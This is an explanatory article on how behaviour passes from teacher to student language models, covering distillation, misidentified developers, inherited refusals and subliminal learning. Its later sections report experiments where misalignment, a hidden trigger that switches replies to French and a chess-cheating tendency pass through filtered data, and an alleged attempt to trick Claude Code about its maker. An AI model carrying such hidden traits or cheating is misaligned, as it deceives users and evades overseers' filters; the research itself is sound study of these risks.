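Student models copy their teachers' wording, tone and refusal habits, and some claim to be another company's model. There is less evidence that they copy opinions. Copying is hard to prove from resemblance alone, because models from different companies learned from many of the same human-written pages.

### What text and probabilities carry

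A teacher model that writes training text determines the topic, the wording, how firmly claims are stated and whether a question is answered at all. The student learns all of these together, because the training loss does not distinguish mannerisms from facts.

Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine, and the teacher begins its answer with "You should". The next token largely determines what kind of answer the user gets.

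| Next token | Kind of answer | Teacher's probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | refers the user to a doctor | 60% | 83% |
| not | advises against stopping | 25% | 14% |
| probably | hedges | 10% | 2% |
| stop | advises stopping | 5% | under 1% |

A hard-label example contains only one of these tokens. Over thousands of examples, the student learns roughly the proportions in the text, which match the teacher's probabilities only if the developer samples at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%, so the student learns to refer users to doctors even more often than the teacher would.

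A soft label shows the student all four probabilities at once. If the student instead gets 20 hard-label examples sampled at a temperature of 1, there is a 36% chance that "stop" never appears. But companies that sell access to closed models reveal few or none of these probabilities, so anyone distilling a competitor's closed model usually has to train on the text it generates.

### Distillation during pretraining

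Some developers use soft labels in pretraining itself. Google trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, released in 2024, on a larger model's probabilities for the next token instead of only the actual next token. In a test, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 60.3 without one. In 2025, Google used distillation to train every size of Gemma 3. To save computation, it drew 256 tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities and ignored the rest of the vocabulary.

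Training a student on its teacher's next-token probabilities passes on different things from training it on synthetic text. If the training documents are human-written, people determine the topics and wording, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities of what comes next. The student can therefore learn the teacher's inaccurate probabilities even if the text has no errors.

Busbridge and colleagues at Apple fitted scaling laws to distilled pretraining in 2025. They found that distillation saves compute when a suitable teacher already exists or will train several students. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary pretraining is usually the better use of compute. A stronger teacher can produce a worse student when the gap in ability between them is too large.

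The same year, Goyal and colleagues found that distilled pretraining made models better at producing at least one correct answer in many attempts, but worse at learning from examples in the prompt. Soft labels help most where many continuations are plausible and add little where only one is right, as when a model has to repeat a name from earlier in the text. A student that uses its prompt less will depend more on what it learned in pretraining, much of which came from the teacher.

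### Models that give another company's name

The most obvious sign of inheritance is a model that misidentifies its developer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did this, including a Mistral model that named Anthropic as its developer. Five models named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. The counts exceed 11 because some models gave different answers to different kinds of prompt. An Arcee model, for example, named both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

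The name ChatGPT dates from late 2022, so shared human data from before then cannot explain why a model calls itself ChatGPT. But these answers don't show that the model's developer distilled ChatGPT or any other model named, because recent web pages contain many chatbot transcripts and articles about chatbots. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. Google had little reason to distil Wenxin, so Chinese web text is a likelier source. When users noticed that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, resembled OpenAI's, iFlytek blamed a common dataset that included links to OpenAI's developer pages.

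Some models also have a closer connection than distillation to the company they name. TNG Tech is known for assembling models from DeepSeek's published weights, so its model may have been nearly right when it named DeepSeek.

The test can also miss a teacher's influence. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used prompts designed to make models reveal a hidden identity, and in some answers the model refused to play a role and then called itself Claude. But Microsoft's Phi-4, which relied heavily on text from GPT models, did not show the most confusion about its identity. The paper attributes this to careful selection of the data about the model's identity, and also warns that a model may invent a name. A wrong name is therefore a reason to investigate a model's training data, but a correct name is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on another model's text.

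### Phrasing and refusals

Controlled experiments give much better evidence of copying, because researchers can compare a student before and after training. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens from ChatGPT. Human raters found the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but more specific tests showed that the students had learned its confident, well-organised style while closing little of the gap in factual accuracy on subjects the training examples did not cover.

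A shared teacher can also make different models hard to tell apart. In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which model had written a text, and it distinguished Meta's chat version of Llama from Google's chat version of Gemma almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned the two base models on the same conversations written by ChatGPT, the classifier did only a little better than chance. The base models had different pretraining data, so shared human text does not explain the change.

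Refusals spread in the same way, since models imitate them like any other text. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request on the grounds that it would violate OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer explained that the web was full of ChatGPT output and that xAI had accidentally included some in Grok's training data. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that Grok inherited the refusal from OpenAI's model through a web crawl.

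Similarity to a teacher's answers is a poor test of distillation when the student is small. DeepSeek trained a family of open models on the output of its reasoning model R1, so their teacher is known. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* found that the 1.5-billion-parameter student's answers were less similar to R1's than those of larger students. A low similarity score could therefore mean that a model had a different teacher, or that it was too small to copy its teacher closely.

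### Political leanings

Shared human data is a much stronger alternative explanation when models have similar opinions. Two models may favour the same policy because one trained on the other's answers, because both trained on the same newspaper articles, or because both companies hired raters with similar views. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one student on different teachers' answers to the same questions, then ask the copies about political subjects absent from the data.

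A developer can also give a student a leaning that the teacher doesn't normally show, by asking the teacher for training text that expresses it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts linked to DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. Anthropic inferred this purpose from the requests and did not measure any change in DeepSeek's models.

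Some of the same accounts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way doesn't have to be trained on any text Claude wrote, but it learns to write what Claude scores highly. It could therefore pick up Claude's preferences about tone, caution or political balance wherever the criteria leave room for judgement.

### Why unrelated models give similar answers

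Models from competing companies often give similar answers to open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests with no single right answer. It scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. Across 25 models, the average score for answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

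DeepSeek-V3's responses had a similarity score of 0.82 with those of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with those of GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but they could not test either because the companies keep their training data private.

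*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to unrelated requests make a baseline that is easy to exceed, because any two descriptions of an iPhone case will share a subject, a format and many words. The researchers therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. They found that 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used for strong similarity. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither group compared the models with people answering the same requests.

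The dispute over one request, for a metaphor about time, shows what is at stake. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, with many less common comparisons. To summarise such a spread, they calculate an effective number of ideas from each idea's share pᵢ:

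effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Ten equally common ideas give an effective number of 10. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, so the correction makes the concentration on one image look stronger. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

People compared time to a river long before computers existed, and advertisers urged customers to "elevate" things before GPT-4o did, so both similarities could have come from shared human text. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT and Qwen models resembled other companies' models more than most did, as we would expect if many developers had used them as teachers. But a model that usually gives the most conventional answer would also resemble the others. The studies show considerable similarity between models but don't establish what caused it. Researchers could learn more by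 testing models before post-training and including some whose pretraining data ends before ChatGPT's release.

### Why a post-trained generator narrows the range

Most generators of synthetic text have been through post-training, because a model that only predicts text follows instructions badly. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured how post-training affects the variety of what models write. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four Qwen2.5 and four Llama 3 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model then labelled eight features of every story, such as the main character's name, the location and the cultural context.

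Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training, the larger models wrote less varied stories. Asking for several different stories in one prompt helped but did not close the gap with the base models.

Springer and colleagues explain the loss by splitting a response y to a prompt x into a choice of content, z, and a way of expressing it:

P(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z) dz

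R is the probability of choosing each kind of content, and Q is the probability of the wording given that content. Developers fine-tune a model mainly to improve Q, so that it gives clear and helpful answers. But fine-tuning examples cover far less content than the web, and ordinary training also makes the model imitate the examples' narrow R. A larger model fits the examples more closely and so loses more variety. In their own training runs, Springer and colleagues found that variety fell further as they added fine-tuning examples.

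To test the explanation, they labelled documents by subject during pretraining and then, during fine-tuning, stopped the model from updating its predictions of those labels. For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this removed about 85% of the gap in variety on the story test, which is good evidence that the narrow choice of content in the examples caused most of the loss of variety.

A student trained on text from such a generator inherits its narrower range of choices. Suppose a base model sets its stories in 20 cities equally often, while the post-trained version sets 80% of them in one city and divides the rest equally among the other 19. The effective number of cities falls from 20 to about 3, even though all 20 still appear. The student learns the 80% share as if it were typical of stories in general.

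Rephrasing avoids much of this, because the human source determines the content. When a generator has to choose the content itself, source documents and varied prompts like the K2 team's can widen the range of what it writes, whereas extra sampling from a single prompt would not.

### Distillation between companies

Companies also train models on their competitors' output, so traits can pass between models from different developers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and called this distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

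The agencies' lists mostly cover coding, reasoning, mathematics and software tool use, but DeepSeek's also includes creative writing and coaching, where a teacher's manner matters more. The agencies also allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. If the trick worked, Claude Code's text could name MiniMax as its maker, so a student's answer about its own identity would no longer be evidence that it was trained on Claude's output.

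China rejected the accusation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance", and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. They also point out that the agencies published no evidence.

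Moonshot had faced a similar accusation in July, when a White House official said it had used Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, quotes Kimi team member Randy Xia, who replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, too short a gap to train a frontier model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot pretrained K3 on Fable's text, but two weeks could be enough for a last round of fine-tuning.

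The agencies' account also has inconsistent dates. They list Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, a month after R1, and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Evidence that the practice exists is firmer. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

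Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) agreed with the official, finding that much of the apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. None of them compares the same model trained with and without text from American models.

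A small amount of text can change a model's manner, so inherited behaviour does not depend on who is right about capabilities. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, which is under 0.2% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run. But a model acquires most of its conversational habits during fine-tuning, and one of Poolside's fine-tuning passes used a similar amount, 40 billion tokens.

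The companies choose which of those habits to collect. Anthropic warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards. It gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound up to a point. A developer who requests only coding tasks and discards the refusals gives the student few refusals to imitate. But the student may still copy how Claude plans, comments its code or reports success, and some traits can pass through text that never shows them. The US agencies also advise American companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so a student could inherit faults that its teacher doesn't show to ordinary users.

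This exchange includes model weights as well as text from American models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A model built from another company's weights keeps all of the original's behaviour, including what it refuses to do and how it answers political questions, until further training changes it.

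## How can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

A teacher model's preference slightly changes the probabilities of everything it writes, including text on unrelated subjects. A student model that trains on enough of this text can pick up the preference too, even if no reader could detect it in the text. The effect is strong and well documented when the teacher and student start from the same weights. It is weaker and less reliable between unrelated models, and nobody has tested it in a full pretraining run.

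### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave the effect its name. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They took GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave it a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) saying that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of random-looking numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
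3. A program discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the required format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. This was the student.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

Students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version of the paper published in *Nature*. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal 12% of the time. This control matters because training on any number lists might have changed the student's favourite animal. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with computer code in place of numbers.

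Cloud and colleagues then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model on code with security holes can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used such a model as the teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still became misaligned. In another experiment, the teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems, and they kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. Students trained on this reasoning gave misaligned answers, while students of aligned teachers did not.

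The filters might have missed some hint of the trait. Cloud and colleagues checked by asking language models to detect it and by reading many examples themselves, but neither method worked reliably. Stronger evidence against a missed hint is that the same data had little effect on other models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pass its preference to a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a hint whose meaning was not specific to one model, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn from it too. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same saved set of weights.

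### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

This can happen in a model with only two weights, a and b. Suppose its answer to a number question is a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both weights start at 1. Someone makes a teacher by raising b to 1.2, which also changes its number answer from 2 to 2.2. The student starts with both weights at 1 and trains only to answer 2.2. Raising either weight helps equally, so training raises both to 1.1. The student now gives the teacher's number, and its liking for owls has risen half as much as the teacher's.

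The general argument has the same form. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and εv the small change that turned a copy of the model into the teacher. J is a table showing how much each output responds to each weight. For small changes:

teacher's output − original output ≈ εJv

If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, with a step of size η, its weights change by:

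u = ηε JᵀJv

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then:

u · v = ηε ‖Jv‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its output for this data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) gives the change in the student's squared distance from the teacher as ‖u‖² − 2ε(u · v). When the step is small, the second term is larger than the first, so the student ends up closer to the teacher.

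This can happen whether the data is about owls or numbers, but it depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. If the student starts from different weights, the change that best reproduces the teacher's numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

The theorem proves less than the experiments found. It guarantees that the student's weights move towards the teacher's, but the rest of the change in those weights could raise or lower the student's preference for owls. It also covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many and usually uses sampled text, which adds noise.

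The noise helps explain why demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports. Suppose each example pushes the student 0.01 units towards the trait, but also pushes it about 1 unit towards or away from the trait at random. After 10,000 examples, the consistent pushes add up to 100 units, and the random ones typically add up to about 100 in one direction or the other. After a million examples, the totals are 10,000 and about 1,000, so the trait stands out from the noise.

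### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

Number lists are rare in pretraining data, but rephrased text is common. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a preference could pass through paraphrases. The teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, was given a prompt saying that it loved a particular animal. It then wrote several paraphrases of each of 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance". A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal.

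They fine-tuned one student, a fresh GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and a second on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how much more often the first student chose the animal than the second did.

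| Animal | Sentences on unrelated subjects | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | not tested |

A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of insults to dolphins came to prefer dolphins. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect, so reading about dolphins doesn't by itself explain the preference. The dolphin-loving teacher also softened few of the insults. Gisler and colleagues found that seven of the accepted sentences they checked about dolphins, or 0.3%, were softened or reversed, as were two about eagles.

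So the generator's wording alone can pass on a preference, even when the source supplies all the content. But Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, trained the student only on paraphrases, and made ten passes over them. Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. Their setup is also very different from training a new model on a single pass over another company's rephrased web pages, mixed with human text.

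### Ordinary data chosen for a hidden effect

The teacher doesn't have to write the data. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) produced similar effects by selecting examples from existing preference datasets. These datasets pair a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and developers use them to make a model more likely to give the better answer.

Their method, logit-linear selection, scores each pair by how much a system prompt s increases a model's preference for the better answer. With p for the user's prompt, r⁺ for the better answer and r⁻ for the worse one:

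score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained a student on them without the system prompt. When the system prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish, the student answered in Spanish even though the dataset contained no Spanish. Students trained on other selections acquired a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

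The explanation rests on a regularity in language models. The log-probability of an answer is approximately the product of two vectors (lists of numbers), one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and answer together:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

The vectors have about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts, so most examples overlap slightly with most behaviours, either positively or negatively. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, describe fine-tuning as moving the model's default behaviour towards the sum of the examples' vectors. Thousands of tiny overlaps with "answer in Spanish" can add up to a large movement, even though each example looks unrelated to Spanish.

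Under this account, a trait can also pass between different models if they represent prompts and answers in similar ways, because examples that overlap with a behaviour in one model will then tend to overlap with it in another. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that the same selected data worked on models with different architectures.

The researchers chose the examples for their hidden effect, however, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary datasets push models strongly in any one direction. Developers also use models to select pretraining text, but they select for quality. Whether such selection passes on any of the selecting model's other tendencies is an open question.

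### Do the teacher and student have to be the same model?

The theorem shows that shared weights are enough to move a student towards its teacher, but not that they are necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for transfer between versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. Some versions differ only in their random initial weights, the order of their pretraining data or the corpus. The researchers found that some released Pythia models did not differ in the way their labels indicated, so they trained replacements.

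The teachers learned a favourite animal from sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" and then wrote number sequences. For each student, Tang and colleagues measured the probability of the teacher's animal as the next word and compared it with the probability from a control trained on an unmodified model's numbers. They repeated this thousands of times with different training settings and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control. The table shows gains for those students only.

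| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
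| OLMo: same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred in every row, far more often than chance would explain. With different initial weights and data order, for example, 5,010 Pythia students beat every control, whereas chance would rarely produce more than 586. But most students in the cross-model rows did not beat every control, and those that did typically gained only a few points.

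The theorem applies only to the two "same model" rows because it requires both models to have the same weights at the start of fine-tuning. Two Pythia models that start pretraining with the same weights have very different weights by the end. Sharing initial weights still helped transfer in Pythia, but in OLMo sharing a corpus helped at least as much.

These results are compatible with the failures that Cloud and colleagues reported, because a test of a few model pairs can easily miss an effect that is usually small and appears only with some training settings. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer between models in *Beyond Owls*. They trained an NVIDIA Nemotron model on text from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters, and the student counted no better than before. Some of the largest cross-model gains in Pythia came after long training that damaged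 the student's general language ability, which a developer would probably notice. The training did little such damage in OLMo.

Tang and colleagues also tried soft-label distillation on text that the student wrote. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including from one generation of Qwen to another. Much of this is easier to explain than the number experiments. A teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and the student trains on those probabilities even when the word never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost disappeared.

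Their tests on partly trained models bear more directly on pretraining. Students taken from early in pretraining acquired little from any teacher, but the ability to pick up a preference from numbers rose sharply in later ones. A new model might therefore be largely immune at first and become more susceptible as pretraining continues. However, these students learned the preference in a separate round of fine-tuning, not during pretraining.

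### What in the data carries the trait?

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues still described the mechanism as unclear when their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The trait may pass through how often the teacher uses each number. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists. They then took lists from an unmodified model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists had none of the teacher's ordering and no connection with the prompts, but they still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

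The Pythia figures need careful interpretation because those teachers usually wrote only one number per list, so there was little ordering to destroy, and the artificial lists gave students about ten draws instead of one. When the favourite animal was the dog, artificial lists of a single number kept 29% of the effect. For teachers that wrote longer lists, the artificial versions kept only 11% on average.

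The particular numbers mattered. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers kept the shape of the frequency distribution but reassigned the frequencies to other numbers. In larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers among its answers had nearly eliminated transfer, which suggests that order and context matter more there. The signal probably takes different forms in different models.

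Another explanation, proposed by Zur and colleagues in 2025, is that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers more probable, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues later removed the entangled numbers from the data and still found transfer. They traced it to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. When they excluded those tokens from training, the transfer largely disappeared.

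Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how learning them changes a student's answers about animals. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They calculated the average change that a prompt about loving cats made to the teacher's internal activity. During training, the student's internal activity shifted in nearly the same direction.

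When they removed this vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added it to a model without the prompt, students trained on that model's numbers acquired the preference. Reversing the shift inside a trained student removed more than half of its new behaviour. The vector also helped predict which traits would pass to students. Steering could not make Qwen2.5 prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and its students did not learn those preferences from numbers either.

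This is the best-supported account of how simple preferences transfer. It also explains why unrelated models rarely affect each other, since the same vector has different side effects on numbers in different models. But it leaves some of the effect unexplained. Tang and colleagues found that the strength of a Pythia teacher's preference predicted transfer about as well as steering did, and that adding steering to preference strength barely improved the prediction.

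Dubiński and colleagues tested the account on skills. After training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, their best student counted letters correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%. The best steering vector they found reached 48.8%. On counts higher than those in its training data, the vector failed completely, while the student still got some right. Subliminal learning can therefore pass on more than a single steering vector can reproduce, at least when the vector acts on only one layer of the model.

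### Is the effect an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product the model adds to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

In LoRA, the rank, r, limits how many independent directions the weight change can have, and α scales its size. Pretraining has no such limit and changes every weight, so if subliminal learning depended on LoRA, it would not affect pretraining.

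In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that transfer depends on LoRA. In their tests, it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weaker at low and high ones, and absent when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning. In their tests, transfer also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight, and did not occur with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights.

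Tang and colleagues found a counterexample to both claims. They fine-tuned all the weights of a small Pythia model with plain gradient descent, and the preference for dogs or lions passed to the student. The effect was weaker than with LoRA, and the students lost some general language ability. When they fine-tuned all the weights with a version of Adam, neither preference passed at any of the eight step sizes they tried.

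*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) largely explains the disagreement. Nief and colleagues had used one step size for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. With the best step size for each rank, transfer of the preference fell as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank of 1 chose cats 87% of the time, while a student trained on all its weights chose them 3% of the time.

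With 500,000 different lists, however, students acquired the preference strongly at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small set was much less effective. High-rank students learned less of the preference from 40 passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset list by list, but that learning the teacher's overall tendency is simpler when the dataset is large. They chose the step size that gave the most transfer, so their figures show what can happen rather than what a typical developer would get.

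The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier to produce. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found it in image-generating models, both at high LoRA ranks and after full fine-tuning.

Nief and colleagues also report a finding that does not depend on rank. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. The best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, close to the original 8.9%. Much of the student's new preference therefore depended on words that appeared in every training example. Pretraining documents have no such fixed opening, so the effect there might be weaker or less dependent on context.

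### More than favourite animals

A preference for a particular animal is easy to measure but harmless, so Dubiński and colleagues tested traits closer to those that worry safety researchers. One was a hidden rule that makes a model switch to French when a prompt contains a female name. Another was cheating at chess, for which they steered a teacher model to tamper with the game and trained student models on its lists of numbers.

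| Trait | Comparison | Student | Teacher | What the student imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% | text |
| Answering in French after a female name | 0% after a male name | 23.5% | 95.5% | probabilities |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | nearly 100% | probabilities |

The last column matters because synthetic pretraining text contains only the words, not the teacher's probabilities. The French rule did pass through sampled numbers alone, but only with 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%. In another test, the teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function. Students that imitated the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text partly learned the function, while students that trained on the text itself learned only the format of the answers. Letter counting passed through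 text far more easily, perhaps because the original model could already do it to some extent.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nobody has shown subliminal learning in a trillion-token pretraining mix with text from several generators. Researchers have tested it by fine-tuning finished or partly trained models, usually on text from a single teacher. These experiments differ from pretraining in several ways, some of which could make the effect stronger in pretraining and others weaker.

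Pretraining could easily include enough data to pass on a trait. If a number list has about 40 tokens, the 500,000 lists that were enough for full fine-tuning come to 20 million tokens, a millionth of a 20-trillion-token mix. A single generator can supply trillions of tokens. Almost all of its text would also be new to the student, the condition that helped most in Feng and colleagues' tests.

However, a new model starts pretraining from random weights, so the theorem doesn't apply, and transfer between unrelated models is weak. Other text would also dilute the signal. When Tang and colleagues left ordinary numbers in a list beside those drawn from the teacher's frequencies, the effect fell sharply. If the data came from several generators, their opposing preferences might partly cancel out, while tendencies they share, such as a chatbot's politeness, would add up. Text that openly displays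 those shared tendencies would probably teach them faster than the hidden signal would.

The conditions for strong transfer are more common after pretraining than during it. Developers often fine-tune a base model on text from an earlier version built on the same base. The case of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o suggests that separate commercial products can also share a starting point. A trait could pass between models this way even after a company removes it from the visible training examples, and filtering the text for signs of the trait would not reliably stop it. This does not establish whether the trait would survive ten generations.

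Researchers could afford to test this directly by pretraining small models. They could have one generator rephrase the same web pages twice, once with a hidden preference and once without, then train otherwise identical models from scratch on each version and compare their answers. By varying the share of rephrased text and the number of generators, they could measure how quickly dilution weakens the effect. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the result holds at scale.

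## Do inherited traits fade, persist or grow over many generations?

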